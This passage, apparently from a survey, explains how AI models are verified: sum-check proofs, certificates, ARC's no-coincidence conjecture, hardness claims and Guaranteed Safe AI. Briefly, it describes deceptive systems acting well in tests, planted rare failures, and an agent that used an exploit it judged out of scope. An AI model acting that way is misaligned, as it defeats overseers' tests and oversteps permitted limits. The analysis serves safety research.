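Later programs improved on both versions. ProVe_SLR made exact counts possible on ACAS Xu networks, as in the table above. ε-ProVe computes an upper limit with 99.9% confidence in about a minute. Its limits for the same three networks were 3.61%, 0.73% and 4.52%. The program by Boetius and colleagues gave smaller upper limits for two of the three in 10 seconds, and its limits are certain.

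### A full object detector

None of these methods comes close to handling YOLO, a widely used family of networks that find and label objects in pictures. A YOLO network reads 640 by 640 pixels in three colours, or about 1.2 million numbers. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory.

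They ask whether small random changes to a picture can make the detector miss an object. Their method has three steps:

1. It runs the network on thousands of randomly changed versions of the picture and estimates a range for every output number.
2. It uses an optimisation program to check every combination of outputs in those ranges. This step covers the stage of YOLO that removes overlapping detections, which earlier verification work left out.
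3. If some combination would lose the object, it uses more samples to judge whether the network can actually produce outputs near it. If that seems unlikely, it excludes that part of the range and checks again.

A sample of 37,000 gives 98% confidence that the probability of missing the object is at most 2%. This guarantee holds only for one object in one picture, under random changes of up to 1/255 or 2/255 of the brightness range. It doesn't cover changes that an attacker chooses.

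Plain testing can give the same guarantee with far fewer samples. If the complete detector finds the object in 194 randomly changed pictures in a row, its miss rate is at most 2% with 98% confidence, because $0.98^{194}$ is just below 0.02. Liu and colleagues compare their method with others that also estimate output ranges and need millions of samples, but not with this test. One advantage of an output range over a count of failures is that the same range can be used to check several properties, including ones the user thinks of later, without new samples for each.

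### Compared with random testing

| Method | Certainty | Main obstacle | Scale so far | Threshold of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Statistical | Small thresholds | Any model that can run | 3 billion failure-free tests |
| Box splitting | Certain, apart from rounding | Number of inputs | 5 to 9 inputs, a few hundred units | Feasible only if almost all of the probability lies in provably safe boxes |
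| Counting with a SAT solver | Statistical, with a risk the user chooses | Difficulty of the formula | Binarised networks with about 50,000 parameters | About as many solver calls as for any other threshold |

Random testing also needs less information about the inputs. A tester can photograph a thousand streets without knowing the probability of any picture. Box splitting, however, needs a formula for the probability that an input falls in a box, and counting needs a way to generate the inputs from random bits. For image classifiers, guaranteed ranges therefore usually bound the error rate on artificially noisy copies of one picture instead of on the pictures a camera will take.

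Box splitting and random testing can also work together. Suppose a verifier has proved that boxes containing 99.9% of the probability are safe and left the remaining 0.1% undecided. The overall error rate is then at most one in a million if the error rate within the undecided part is at most one in a thousand. A tester who draws inputs only from that part needs 2,995 failure-free tests to establish this at 95% confidence, compared with about 3 million when drawing from the whole distribution.

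## When another system supplies the proof

Suppose a powerful computer has worked out that a model makes no errors, and reports this to a user. The user can't repeat the calculation on a laptop and doesn't trust the computer. Because the claim is a coNP statement, it may have no short written proof. A short exchange can still convince the user if the user asks questions that the computer can't predict.

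### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a user that a claim is true. The user can flip coins but has only polynomial time. An honest prover succeeds with high probability if the claim is true, and every prover fails with high probability if the claim is false.

*Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) showed that coNP-complete problems have interactive proofs, contrary to what theorists generally believed. Its protocol proves the value of a matrix's permanent. Since computing permanents is #P-complete, Toda's theorem extends the result to the whole polynomial hierarchy. Lund and colleagues credit Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, with versions that count the variable settings that satisfy a formula. Counting a model's errors requires this form, whose core is now called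 the sum-check protocol.

The first step turns the condition for an error into a polynomial. NOT $x$ becomes $1 - x$, $x$ AND $y$ becomes $xy$, and $x$ OR $y$ becomes $1 - (1-x)(1-y)$. On zeros and ones the polynomial gives the usual truth values, but the user can also evaluate it at other numbers. The formula (a AND b) OR NOT a, used earlier as a model, is false only at a = 1, b = 0. Its error indicator is therefore

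$$E(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2),$$

which is 1 on that input and 0 on the other three. The number of errors is the sum of $E$ over all four inputs.

The prover claims that this sum is 1. All arithmetic is modulo 7, meaning only the remainder after division by 7 matters, so −10 is the same as 4.

1. The prover replaces $x_1$ with an unknown $X$ and adds up over $x_2$, which gives $X(1-0) + X(1-1) = X$. It sends the polynomial $X$. The user checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed count: 0 + 1 = 1.
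2. The user picks a random number from 0 to 6, say 5. The prover's polynomial gives 5 there, so the prover now has to show that $E(5, 0) + E(5, 1) = 5$.
3. The prover sends $5(1 - X)$. The user checks the values at 0 and 1 again: 5 + 0 = 5.
4. The user picks another random number, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives $5(1-3) = -10$, or 4. The user computes $E(5, 3)$ directly, also gets 4, and accepts.

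The user evaluated $E$ only once, at a point that isn't a possible input. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum that the prover still has to justify, so a formula with 100 variables takes 100 rounds.

### How a false claim fails

Suppose the prover claims that there are no errors. It can't send $X$, because 0 + 1 is not 0. It has to send a wrong polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0 modulo 7, such as $5X + 1$, which gives 1 and 6. Two different polynomials of degree 1 agree on at most one number modulo 7, and these two agree only at 5. If the user picks 5, the prover can answer honestly from then on, and the user will accept the false claim.

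If the random number is any of the other six, the prover is left with a new false claim. At 2, for example, its polynomial gives 11, which is 4 modulo 7, while the correct sum is 2. The prover then has to send a second wrong polynomial, which fails the final check unless the second random number is the one point where it agrees with the correct polynomial. The prover therefore has two chances of 1/7 to escape detection, so a false claim survives with probability at most 13/49, or about 27%.

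In general, as Tang, in *Sumcheck*, shows, the probability is at most

$$\frac{dm}{p},$$

where $m$ is the number of variables, $d$ the highest power of any one variable, and $p$ the modulus, which has to be prime. A larger modulus gives the user more numbers to choose from, but the wrong polynomial still agrees with the right one on at most $d$ of them. With a modulus of about $2^{61}$, the chance of missing a lie in the example falls below one in $10^{18}$. The modulus also has to exceed the largest possible count, since modulo 7 one error looks the same as eight.

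The exchange between prover and verifier stays short for larger models. The earlier circuit with 100 input bits and 5,000 gates becomes a formula with about 5,100 variables and 15,000 short clauses. The power of each variable is at most the number of clauses containing it, so the prover sends about 50,000 numbers in total. With a modulus near $2^{128}$, these numbers take up 800 kilobytes, and the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below $10^{-33}$.

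The user learns the exact number of errors. On uniform inputs, this settles the exact-threshold question for any ε, even though that question is PP-complete. But if the prover fails to convince the user, the user learns nothing about the model, because an honest prover may have been unable to compute the answers.

### What the prover has to compute

The prover's first message is a sum over all settings of the remaining variables. With 100 variables, the prover must sum over $2^{99}$ settings for each of at least two values of $X$, which would take the same 40 trillion years as exhaustive checking. A prover may find a shortcut for a particular formula. But because the claim includes the number of errors, a prover that succeeds on every formula has to solve a #P-complete problem, even though sum-check lets the verifier check the result with little computation.

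The protocol also depends on the prover sending its polynomial before the user picks a number. If the prover had known that the user would pick 5, it would have sent $5X + 1$ and succeeded. Many rounds also seem to be necessary. Lund and colleagues point out that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if every problem in coNP had an interactive proof with a fixed number of rounds.

In practice, cryptography can replace the user's random choices. The prover computes each challenge by applying a hash function to its own earlier messages, which turns the conversation into a file that anyone can check later. This doesn't give coNP short proofs in the strict sense, because some files that pass the check support false claims, although such files are too hard to find, assuming the hash function is secure.

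Proof systems of this kind are called SNARKs, and Thaler (2025) argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that the fastest ones get their speed from sum-check. SNARKs are useful for calculations that the prover can actually carry out. For example, a company could commit to a model's secret weights, receive 3 million random test inputs from the user, and prove that the committed model passed on all of them. This would give the user the same statistical evidence as running the tests themselves.

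An untrusted program can serve as the prover for its own answers. Lund and colleagues describe a method that queries a program meant to compute permanents and concludes, with high confidence, either that a given answer is right or that the program gets some permanent wrong.

### Certificates from neural network verifiers

A branch-and-bound verifier can produce a written proof that requires no interaction, as in the proposal by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues described earlier. The proof lists the branches of the search and, for each branch, gives numbers by which to multiply the network's inequalities so that they add up to a contradiction.

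For example, a verifier can prove that a network computing $y = |x|$ for $x$ between −1 and 1 satisfies $y \leq 1.5$ by ruling out $y > 1.5$ on two branches. On the branch where $x \geq 0$, the network gives $y = x$, and the input range gives $x \leq 1$. Adding these with multipliers of 1 gives $y \leq 1$, which contradicts $y > 1.5$. The other branch works the same way with $-x$. A proof checker only has to confirm that the two branches cover every input and redo the additions. It can use exact fractions, which removes the verifier's rounding errors from the proof, but the network can still make rounding errors when it runs.

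Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. But the certificate must include multipliers for every branch, so it becomes large when there are many branches. If each branch uses 1,000 inequalities and each multiplier takes 8 bytes, the certificate takes 8 kilobytes per branch. That is 8 megabytes for a thousand branches and 8 gigabytes for a million.

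The certificate's size also depends on which proof the verifier finds. For the earlier network that adds up 50 absolute values, interval bounds lead to a proof with $2^{50}$ branches, whose certificate would fill more than a thousand terabytes even at one byte per branch. The proof from linear bounds needs only a few hundred multipliers. But unless NP = coNP, some true properties have no certificates of polynomial length in any format.

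Long certificates take a long time to check and store. A SNARK can reduce what the user has to read. The prover runs the proof checker on the long certificate and sends the user a short proof that the checker accepted it. The prover still has to find and process every branch.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for attaching proofs to individual outputs on the grounds that no fixed formal system can certify all safe behaviour. The paper's theorem doesn't support that claim about formal systems. It states that a formal system can't prove both that an input and output comply with a policy and that they have no description shorter than a certain length. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the second part alone is unprovable. If a program can decide whether an output complies, running it proves compliance, however complicated the output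 is.

### Checking a learned model with less data

A prover can reduce the amount of data the user needs, as well as the computation. In 2021 Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff studied what it takes to check that a classifier's error rate is close to the lowest achievable by any classifier in a given class. An error rate of 30% may be the best possible if the labels are noisy, or it may result from poor training.

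The prover is needed for the hard part, which is showing that no other classifier is much better than the given one. Random testing can easily measure the given classifier's error rate without a prover.

In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2026) study classifiers that answer "yes" when a number between 0 and 1 lies in one of $d$ intervals. For a fixed margin and confidence, learning a nearly optimal classifier takes a number of labelled examples proportional to $d$. With a prover's help, the user needs only a number proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. If $d$ is 10,000, that is 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The honest prover needs more data, proportional to $d^2$.

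The prover divides the range into $N$ pieces of equal probability and sends the user a table of how often each label occurs in each piece. If the table is accurate, the user can work out a nearly optimal set of intervals from it without further data. To test the table, the user compares it with random examples. This takes few examples because two of them start to fall in the same piece after about $\sqrt{N}$ draws, and the pattern of these repeats differs if the table is wrong.

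The saving shrinks as the user asks for more accuracy. For a margin of $\gamma$, the number of examples grows like $1/\gamma^{2.5}$ with the protocol and $1/\gamma^2$ for learning. Ignoring constants again, the protocol needs less data only if $d$ is larger than $1/\gamma$.

Mutreja and Shafer also proved that no class allows a greater saving than this square root. Here $d$ is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If the labels of $d$ equally likely inputs are either pure coin flips or slightly biased in a pattern that the user doesn't know, the best error rate is one half in the first case and a little lower in the second. The user can't tell the cases apart without seeing some inputs more than once. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some other classes allow almost no saving if the protocol has to return a classifier from the class.

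### The no-coincidence conjecture

Sum-check needs a prover that can count the model's errors, and certificates may be too long to write. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, has proposed that a weaker kind of short evidence exists much more often. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggested that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason.

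Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this precise for reversible circuits, in which every gate maps different inputs to different outputs. Let $C$ be such a circuit with $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits. It has the property $P(C)$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, which reads a circuit $C$ and an advice string $\pi$, such that:

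- for every $C$ with the property $P(C)$, some $\pi$ of length polynomial in the size of $C$ makes $V$ accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

If an output that ends in $n$ zeros counts as an error on the inputs that end in $n$ zeros, $P(C)$ is a zero-error question. There are $2^{2n}$ such inputs. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each would give an error with probability $2^{-n}$, so the probability of no errors at all would be about

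$$(1 - 2^{-n})^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n = 10$, there are about a million relevant inputs and 1,024 expected errors, and the chance of no errors is about $10^{-445}$. An error-free circuit therefore probably has some structure that prevents errors. The simplest example flips every bit, so inputs ending in zeros give outputs ending in ones.

Deciding whether $P(C)$ holds is coNP-hard. Any formula with $n$ variables can be turned into a circuit that leaves its last $n$ bits unchanged when the formula is true and flips them when it is false. This circuit is error-free exactly when the formula has no solution. If $V$ had to reject every circuit that makes errors, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC also thinks is false. Requiring $V$ to reject only 99% of random circuits makes the task easier, because $V$ only has to recognise that a circuit differs from a typical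 random one in a way that could explain an absence of errors.

If the conjecture is true, every error-free circuit has short advice that $V$ accepts, even if the circuit has no short proof of correctness. But acceptance would only be evidence that a circuit is error-free, not a proof. By the same kind of estimate, a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has a chance of about $1/e$, or 37%, of being error-free. Since $V$ has to accept every error-free circuit of this type, it will probably also accept many that make errors. The 1% limit applies to random circuits, so it gives no guarantee about a circuit chosen by a dishonest prover.

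The conjecture dates from 2023, according to the Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, and remains open. In the discussion below the version on another site, ARC researchers acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The evidence for it is modest. ARC generated small error-free circuits at random, and their structure was obvious. An analogous statement is true for permanents, but ARC considers that setting too simple to be informative.

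One critic in the discussion objected that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. ARC answers that this applies to unsurprising truths. A one-in-a-thousand coincidence should turn up in a few thousand cases. But the number of circuits of a given size grows only exponentially, while the probability that one is error-free, $e^{-2^n}$, shrinks doubly exponentially, so for large $n$ chance alone shouldn't produce even one error-free circuit. This assumes that random reversible circuits behave like random permutations. *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (2026) calls this assumption wide open, since proving it would also prove P ≠ NP. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under one further assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

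Even if short advice always exists, someone has to find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use such explanations to estimate how often a neural network fails in rare cases. In its June 2026 update, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC concedes that its researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example. It also notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can extract anything from the code beyond what the program outputs. The advice for a scrambled program could be the original program and the random choices used to scramble it, but only whoever did the scrambling would know them. ARC therefore plans to record a network's structure while training creates it.

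In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says that good explanations very likely exist, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is practical for neural networks.

An internal OpenAI model disproved a related ARC conjecture in December 2026, according to Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. The conjecture is a stronger version of ARC's "matching sampling principle", the claim that for any computation with random inputs, some method that analyses the computation itself can estimate the average output at least as well as random sampling. In the stronger version, the method always beats sampling by a certain amount. Hilton and colleagues checked the counterexample in the proof assistant Lean. It does not disprove the original principle or concern the no-coincidence conjecture, and they consider it only a small setback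 for ARC's approach.

### What machine-checked mathematics shows

That counterexample is one of many 2026 results that AI found and that people or programs could check with far less effort. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, states that certain functions built from polynomials are always reversible. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the counterexample fits in a single social media post. To check it, a mathematician computes one determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and confirms that several points give the same output.

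Long proofs can be routine to check too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, reports that AI agents at the company Resolution translated a known theorem, the resolution of singularities, into about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, for an estimated $135,000. Lean checks every step mechanically, so a reader doesn't have to trust the agents but still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

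These successes don't imply that claims about models have short proofs. The Jacobian result is a counterexample, which is an easier case than proving that a model has few or no errors.

Published theorems are also a biased sample of true statements, because mathematicians choose problems they hope have an understandable answer, and a true statement whose shortest proof is astronomically long never gets proved. Training selects a network's weights for good performance on examples. This doesn't favour short proofs unless developers aim for them, as in certified training or safety-by-construction proposals.

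A theorem such as resolution of singularities takes a few lines to state, but the statement that a particular language model makes no errors includes all of the model's weights, perhaps a trillion numbers. A proof that used each weight only once would have more than a million times as many steps as the proof of resolution of singularities has lines.

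## What the hardness results imply for checking capable AI

Some researchers conclude from these hardness results that nobody will be able to verify highly capable AI. They argue that more capable models accept longer inputs and respond to them in more complicated ways, so there are more inputs on which the models could err. People also use these models for more important work, so they need a lower error threshold. Verification then becomes infeasible, according to this argument, because nobody can test every input and the alternative, analysing the model itself, is coNP-hard.

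A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Yao calculates that an AI system making 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, fails every 11.6 days on average, or about 31 times a year.

### Lower thresholds for more capable systems

Yao calls the link between capability and the required threshold "capability-risk scaling". It builds on F-N curves, which engineers use to describe how often society tolerates accidents of different sizes. If an accident kills $N$ people, its acceptable frequency $F$ satisfies

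$$F \cdot N^{\alpha} \leq k$$

for some constants $k$ and $\alpha \geq 1$. Suppose society accepts an accident that kills 10 people once in a thousand years. With $\alpha = 1$, it accepts one that kills 10,000 people once in a million years, and with $\alpha = 2$, once in a billion years.

Yao infers that the acceptable error rate approaches zero as capability grows. The theorem as stated assumes only that the acceptable probability of a catastrophe keeps falling. That isn't enough, because a probability can fall forever without approaching zero (for example, from two in a million towards one in a million). The proof adds the assumption that the possible damage grows without limit. Still, more dangerous systems plausibly need lower thresholds.

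Yao's coNP-completeness theorem requires ε to be below the probability of a single input, so a lower threshold doesn't by itself make the theorem relevant. If all prompts of 1,000 tokens are equally likely, each has probability $10^{-5000}$, and no F-N curve leads to a threshold that low. At a threshold of one in a billion, the model could fail on $10^{4991}$ of these prompts and still pass.

Lower thresholds do make random testing more expensive. Suppose a user wants the probability of any failure during a period $T$ to be at most $q$. If the system makes $n$ decisions in that time, an error rate of $q/n$ is low enough, and certifying it at 95% confidence takes about $3n/q$ failure-free tests. At the system's normal speed, this takes

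$$\frac{3T}{q}.$$

Testing for at most a 1% chance of failure in ten years takes 3,000 years on one copy of the system, or one year on 3,000 copies. Dividing $q$ by ten makes the test ten times as long. This may be impractical, but the testing time has nothing to do with coNP-hardness and does not grow exponentially with the length of the input.

Yao sees three options for developers: limit AI systems to a level of capability they can verify, accept risks they can measure only statistically, or find new approaches that make systems safe by construction. Developers can also combine these, for example by having a small verified program restrict what a large unverified model can do.

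### All models or one model

A coNP-hardness theorem rules out a fast method that works on every model in a class, assuming P ≠ NP. But a developer only has to verify the model that users will run, and can choose which model that is.

The same issue came up in 2021, when Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system, because it could run any program and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is harmful. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that a similar argument would imply that all programs are unpredictable. Yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and engineers routinely reason successfully about much more complicated software.

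Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites Yao's theorem as part of the evidence that general guarantees are out of reach, but accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), randomly perturbing a network's parameters does not make verification easy, unless randomised methods can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. If they cannot, the hardness does not depend on exact parameter values. The result does not establish how hard it is to verify the networks that training produces.

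Yao also argues that safe models are too rare for developers to find, but developers don't pick functions at random. There are $2^{2^m}$ functions that map $m$ bits to one bit, and if only one is safe, then for $m = 10$ the safe share is about $10^{-308}$. The same calculation applies to any fully specified task. For example, only one of these functions correctly computes whether a 10-bit number is even, and a programmer can write it in one line.

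A related theorem in the paper states that the safe settings of a neural network's weights have zero volume, but the proof fails. It defines a network as robustly safe if its safety margin is at least some fixed amount, and states that the margin changes continuously with the weights. A network whose margin is above that amount therefore stays safe under every sufficiently small change to its weights, so the safe settings around it have positive volume. Yao's own experiment also suggests this. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If such policies had zero volume, random sampling would almost surely have found none.

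### Checking outputs instead of models

If an efficient error checker $C$ is available while the model is running, a developer can often avoid the hard problem. The developer builds a new system $M'$ that runs the model, checks its output, and replaces the output with a safe default if it is an error:

$$M'(x) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } C(x, M(x)) = 0, \\ \text{default} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

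If the default is never an error, $M'$ makes no errors, and this short proof works however complicated $M$ is. A model that sorts lists can fall back on an ordinary sorting algorithm. Even the models in the tautology reduction are easy to fix this way, by changing every 0 they output to a 1. Finding out whether the original model ever errs is still coNP-hard, but the developer now needs to know only how often the system falls back on the default, which random testing can measure.

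This method needs a safe default, which some systems lack. An aircraft, for example, can't stop in mid-air. The checker also has to work with only the information available when the model is in use. A tester can mark an image classifier's answers against labels people have given the test pictures, but the pictures it sees later have no labels. If the model errs often, the system will keep falling back to its default and rarely do anything useful.

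### Undecidability

Some of the 2026 papers go further and call verification undecidable. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that checking any non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks, which pass their input through a fixed series of layers, and undecidable for Turing-complete models. A Turing-complete model can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory can. The undecidability result follows from Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

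Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not Turing-complete in this sense, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them. Similarly, the verification problem for the iterated networks that Bournez and colleagues studied becomes undecidable only when the number of steps is unlimited.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finite hardware does not remove the obstacle. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. If each structure represents a hardware configuration, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property holds on all of them. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that an exhaustive search can decide whether it holds on any single one. The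 problem is undecidable only because one certificate has to cover configurations of every size. A company needs to cover only the machines it uses, and for those the obstacle is the time an exhaustive search would take.

### Systems that change themselves

Certifying a system once is less useful if it can rewrite its own code afterwards. Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule $\Phi$ that turns each program into its successor. If $\Phi$ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether applying $\Phi$ will preserve its safety. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe.

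Developers can restrict $\Phi$ so that a system has a lasting safety certificate even while its behaviour keeps changing. Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have one therefore doesn't follow. Suppose a delivery robot can rewrite its route planner any number of times, but a program it can't change limits its speed to 10 kilometres an hour. Its behaviour can keep changing forever, and the speed limit will always hold. The theorem doesn't cover this robot because no permitted change breaks the limit. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such restrictions and counts them as a loss of generality. They are a real loss if the most useful changes are ones that nobody can prove safe.

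A checker, such as a second AI system that reviews each change, doesn't always have to be as powerful as the system it checks. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But in an interactive proof, a user with a laptop can check a count that only a vastly more powerful computer could produce. A developer could similarly require every proposed change to come with a proof that it preserves the safety property, and install the change only if a small fixed program accepts the proof. The system will have to do without some safe changes because it can't find proofs for them.

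### What a verifier is allowed to see

Agarwal's second argument does not depend on the complexity of the model. A verifier that works in polynomial time can test only a limited number of inputs, and another model could give the same answers on all of them but misbehave elsewhere. Agarwal combines this with the hardness result into a trilemma. A verifier can't do all three of the following:

- reject every misaligned model (soundness);
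- accept every aligned model (completeness);
- finish in polynomial time (tractability).

The argument from test inputs is correct if the verifier has access only to the model's answers. But a developer also has the weights, and Agarwal defines the verifier as taking the model itself as input. The paper's main example is a model with one parameter θ between 0 and 1. The model outputs 1 on inputs above θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal points out that tests outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 can't distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. A single test at 0.05 can distinguish them, and a verifier that can read θ needs no tests.

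Agarwal also claims that the testing barrier would remain even if P = NP. This isn't true of the zero-error question for ReLU networks with linear specifications, which is in coNP. If P = NP, an algorithm that reads the weights could answer that question exactly in polynomial time.

To illustrate the trilemma, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval bounds proved this for areas covering up to 49% of the square but not for areas of 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation that full coverage is impossible, but 32 units divide a plane into at most 529 linear regions, and a complete verifier could check them all in about a second. The proof failed because the bounds were too loose, or possibly because the property was false, since the trained network was right on only 95% of a grid of test points.

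Agarwal advises anyone publishing a safety claim to specify which of the three properties it gives up, which inputs and error rate it covers, and what it leaves out. This advice doesn't depend on these theorems. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal notes that OpenAI measured this on an internal set of test prompts and that the figure gives no bound for other prompts.

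### Average inputs and chosen inputs

Random testing avoids the worst-case hardness by measuring an average, which may not be what users need. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety researchers have to provide evidence about what a system can't be made to do, even when users try to provoke it or conditions change. On this view, if a model scores 99.9%, the cases it fails are more informative than the score.

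Suppose one prompt in a billion makes a model reveal private data. An attacker finds such a prompt and posts it online, and the next day one prompt in a thousand is a copy of it. The error rate is now a million times higher, although the model hasn't changed and the original measurement was correct. The earlier bound for a changed distribution doesn't help here, because there is no limit to how much more common an attacker can make a single input than it was in testing.

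Yao defends worst-case analysis on similar grounds. Programmers use the sorting algorithm quicksort although it is slow on some inputs, because those inputs rarely occur. Yao gives four reasons why the same attitude is unsafe for capable AI:

- A misaligned system that optimises for a goal will search for loopholes instead of coming across them by chance.
- More capable systems will be better at this search.
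- A single failure could be irreversible.
- A deceptive system could behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

Großmann describes a 2026 hacking incident that fits the first of these. It involved OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated it. One of the AI agents involved wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A test that samples ordinary tasks may include few such situations, but an agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task can create one.

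Attackers who choose prompts and agents that look for loopholes are good reasons to worry about a model's worst input, but they don't make a given network harder to analyse. The coNP-hardness theorem concerns the hardest models in a class, and the worst input can be trivial to find in other models, such as a network that always gives the same answer. Deception is a partial exception, because an untrusted AI system that designs or trains the model might choose one that is hard to check. The developer can then insist on a model that comes with a proof, if a useful one exists.

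Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models have rare failures that no efficient test can find. An attacker with no more knowledge or computing power than the tester can't find them by searching either. The danger comes from people or systems that know more, such as whoever planted a failure, and from chance, since a model that handles billions of inputs may eventually receive one that triggers a failure. An output checker helps in both cases because it can catch a failure when it happens, even if nobody knew the trigger in advance.

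Testers can also hire attackers and count how often they succeed. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand attempts of the same kind would succeed. This rate is still an average, over attacks instead of ordinary inputs, so it gives no guarantee against attackers who are more skilled or who learn from each other's failures.

Rare failures also matter more when systems are copied or interact. Großmann points out that a system that can replicate itself may spread one failure to many copies. If 10,000 copies of Yao's system run at once, a failure occurs every 100 seconds on average instead of every 11.6 days.

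### Guaranteed safe AI

The idea of checking outputs instead of the whole model is central to a proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex. The proposal has three components:

- a world model, which describes what would happen as a result of each of the AI system's outputs;
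- a safety specification, which defines which outcomes are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks that an output meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The world model and the specification together serve as an error checker. For a robot arm, the world model might predict the arm's path from the motor commands, and the specification might forbid any path that comes within 20 centimetres of a person.

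Andrew Dickson criticises this and similar proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols, while harm happens in the physical world. NASA's engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but the proof covered only the program's internal behaviour, so it didn't guarantee that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Dickson adds that precise predictions require data about initial conditions that nobody can collect for most serious threats, and he expects guarantees to hold for short periods at best.

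Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It needs to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen, and perhaps for more. For example, suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes can always slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second. Ignoring reaction time, its stopping distance is at most

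$$\frac{20^2}{2 \cdot 4} = 50 \text{ metres}.$$

A proof that the car always keeps a 50-metre gap to any obstacle is valid even if the road's exact friction is unknown. On ice, though, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, and it would need 200 metres to stop. A model that always allows for ice would be sound, but the car would then have to keep a 200-metre gap on dry roads too, which would make it useless in a city.

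Ammann proposes to handle errors in the world model by monitoring the system while it runs. If the observations don't match the model's predictions, a simpler backup takes over. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup can still bring the system to safety after the next few steps, which is much easier than verifying a long plan. In the car example, the backup is braking, and the monitor could compare the wheels' grip with the value assumed in the proof.

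One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls such monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. Monitoring is still useful alongside a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only if the world model is sound.

Dickson also objects that advocates of the approach promise a failure rate of zero. Ammann answers that proofs can establish bounds too, such as a chance of at most 1% that a component exceeds 15°C. However, the world model limits how low a useful bound can be. The total probability of failure satisfies

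$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \;\leq\; \Pr[\text{world model unsound}] + \Pr[\text{failure and world model sound}].$$

If the verifier proves a bound of one in a billion for the second term, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the total bound is slightly above 1%. Monitoring can lower the actual risk by catching some cases where the world model is wrong. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, makes the general criticism that a proof based on a world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality.

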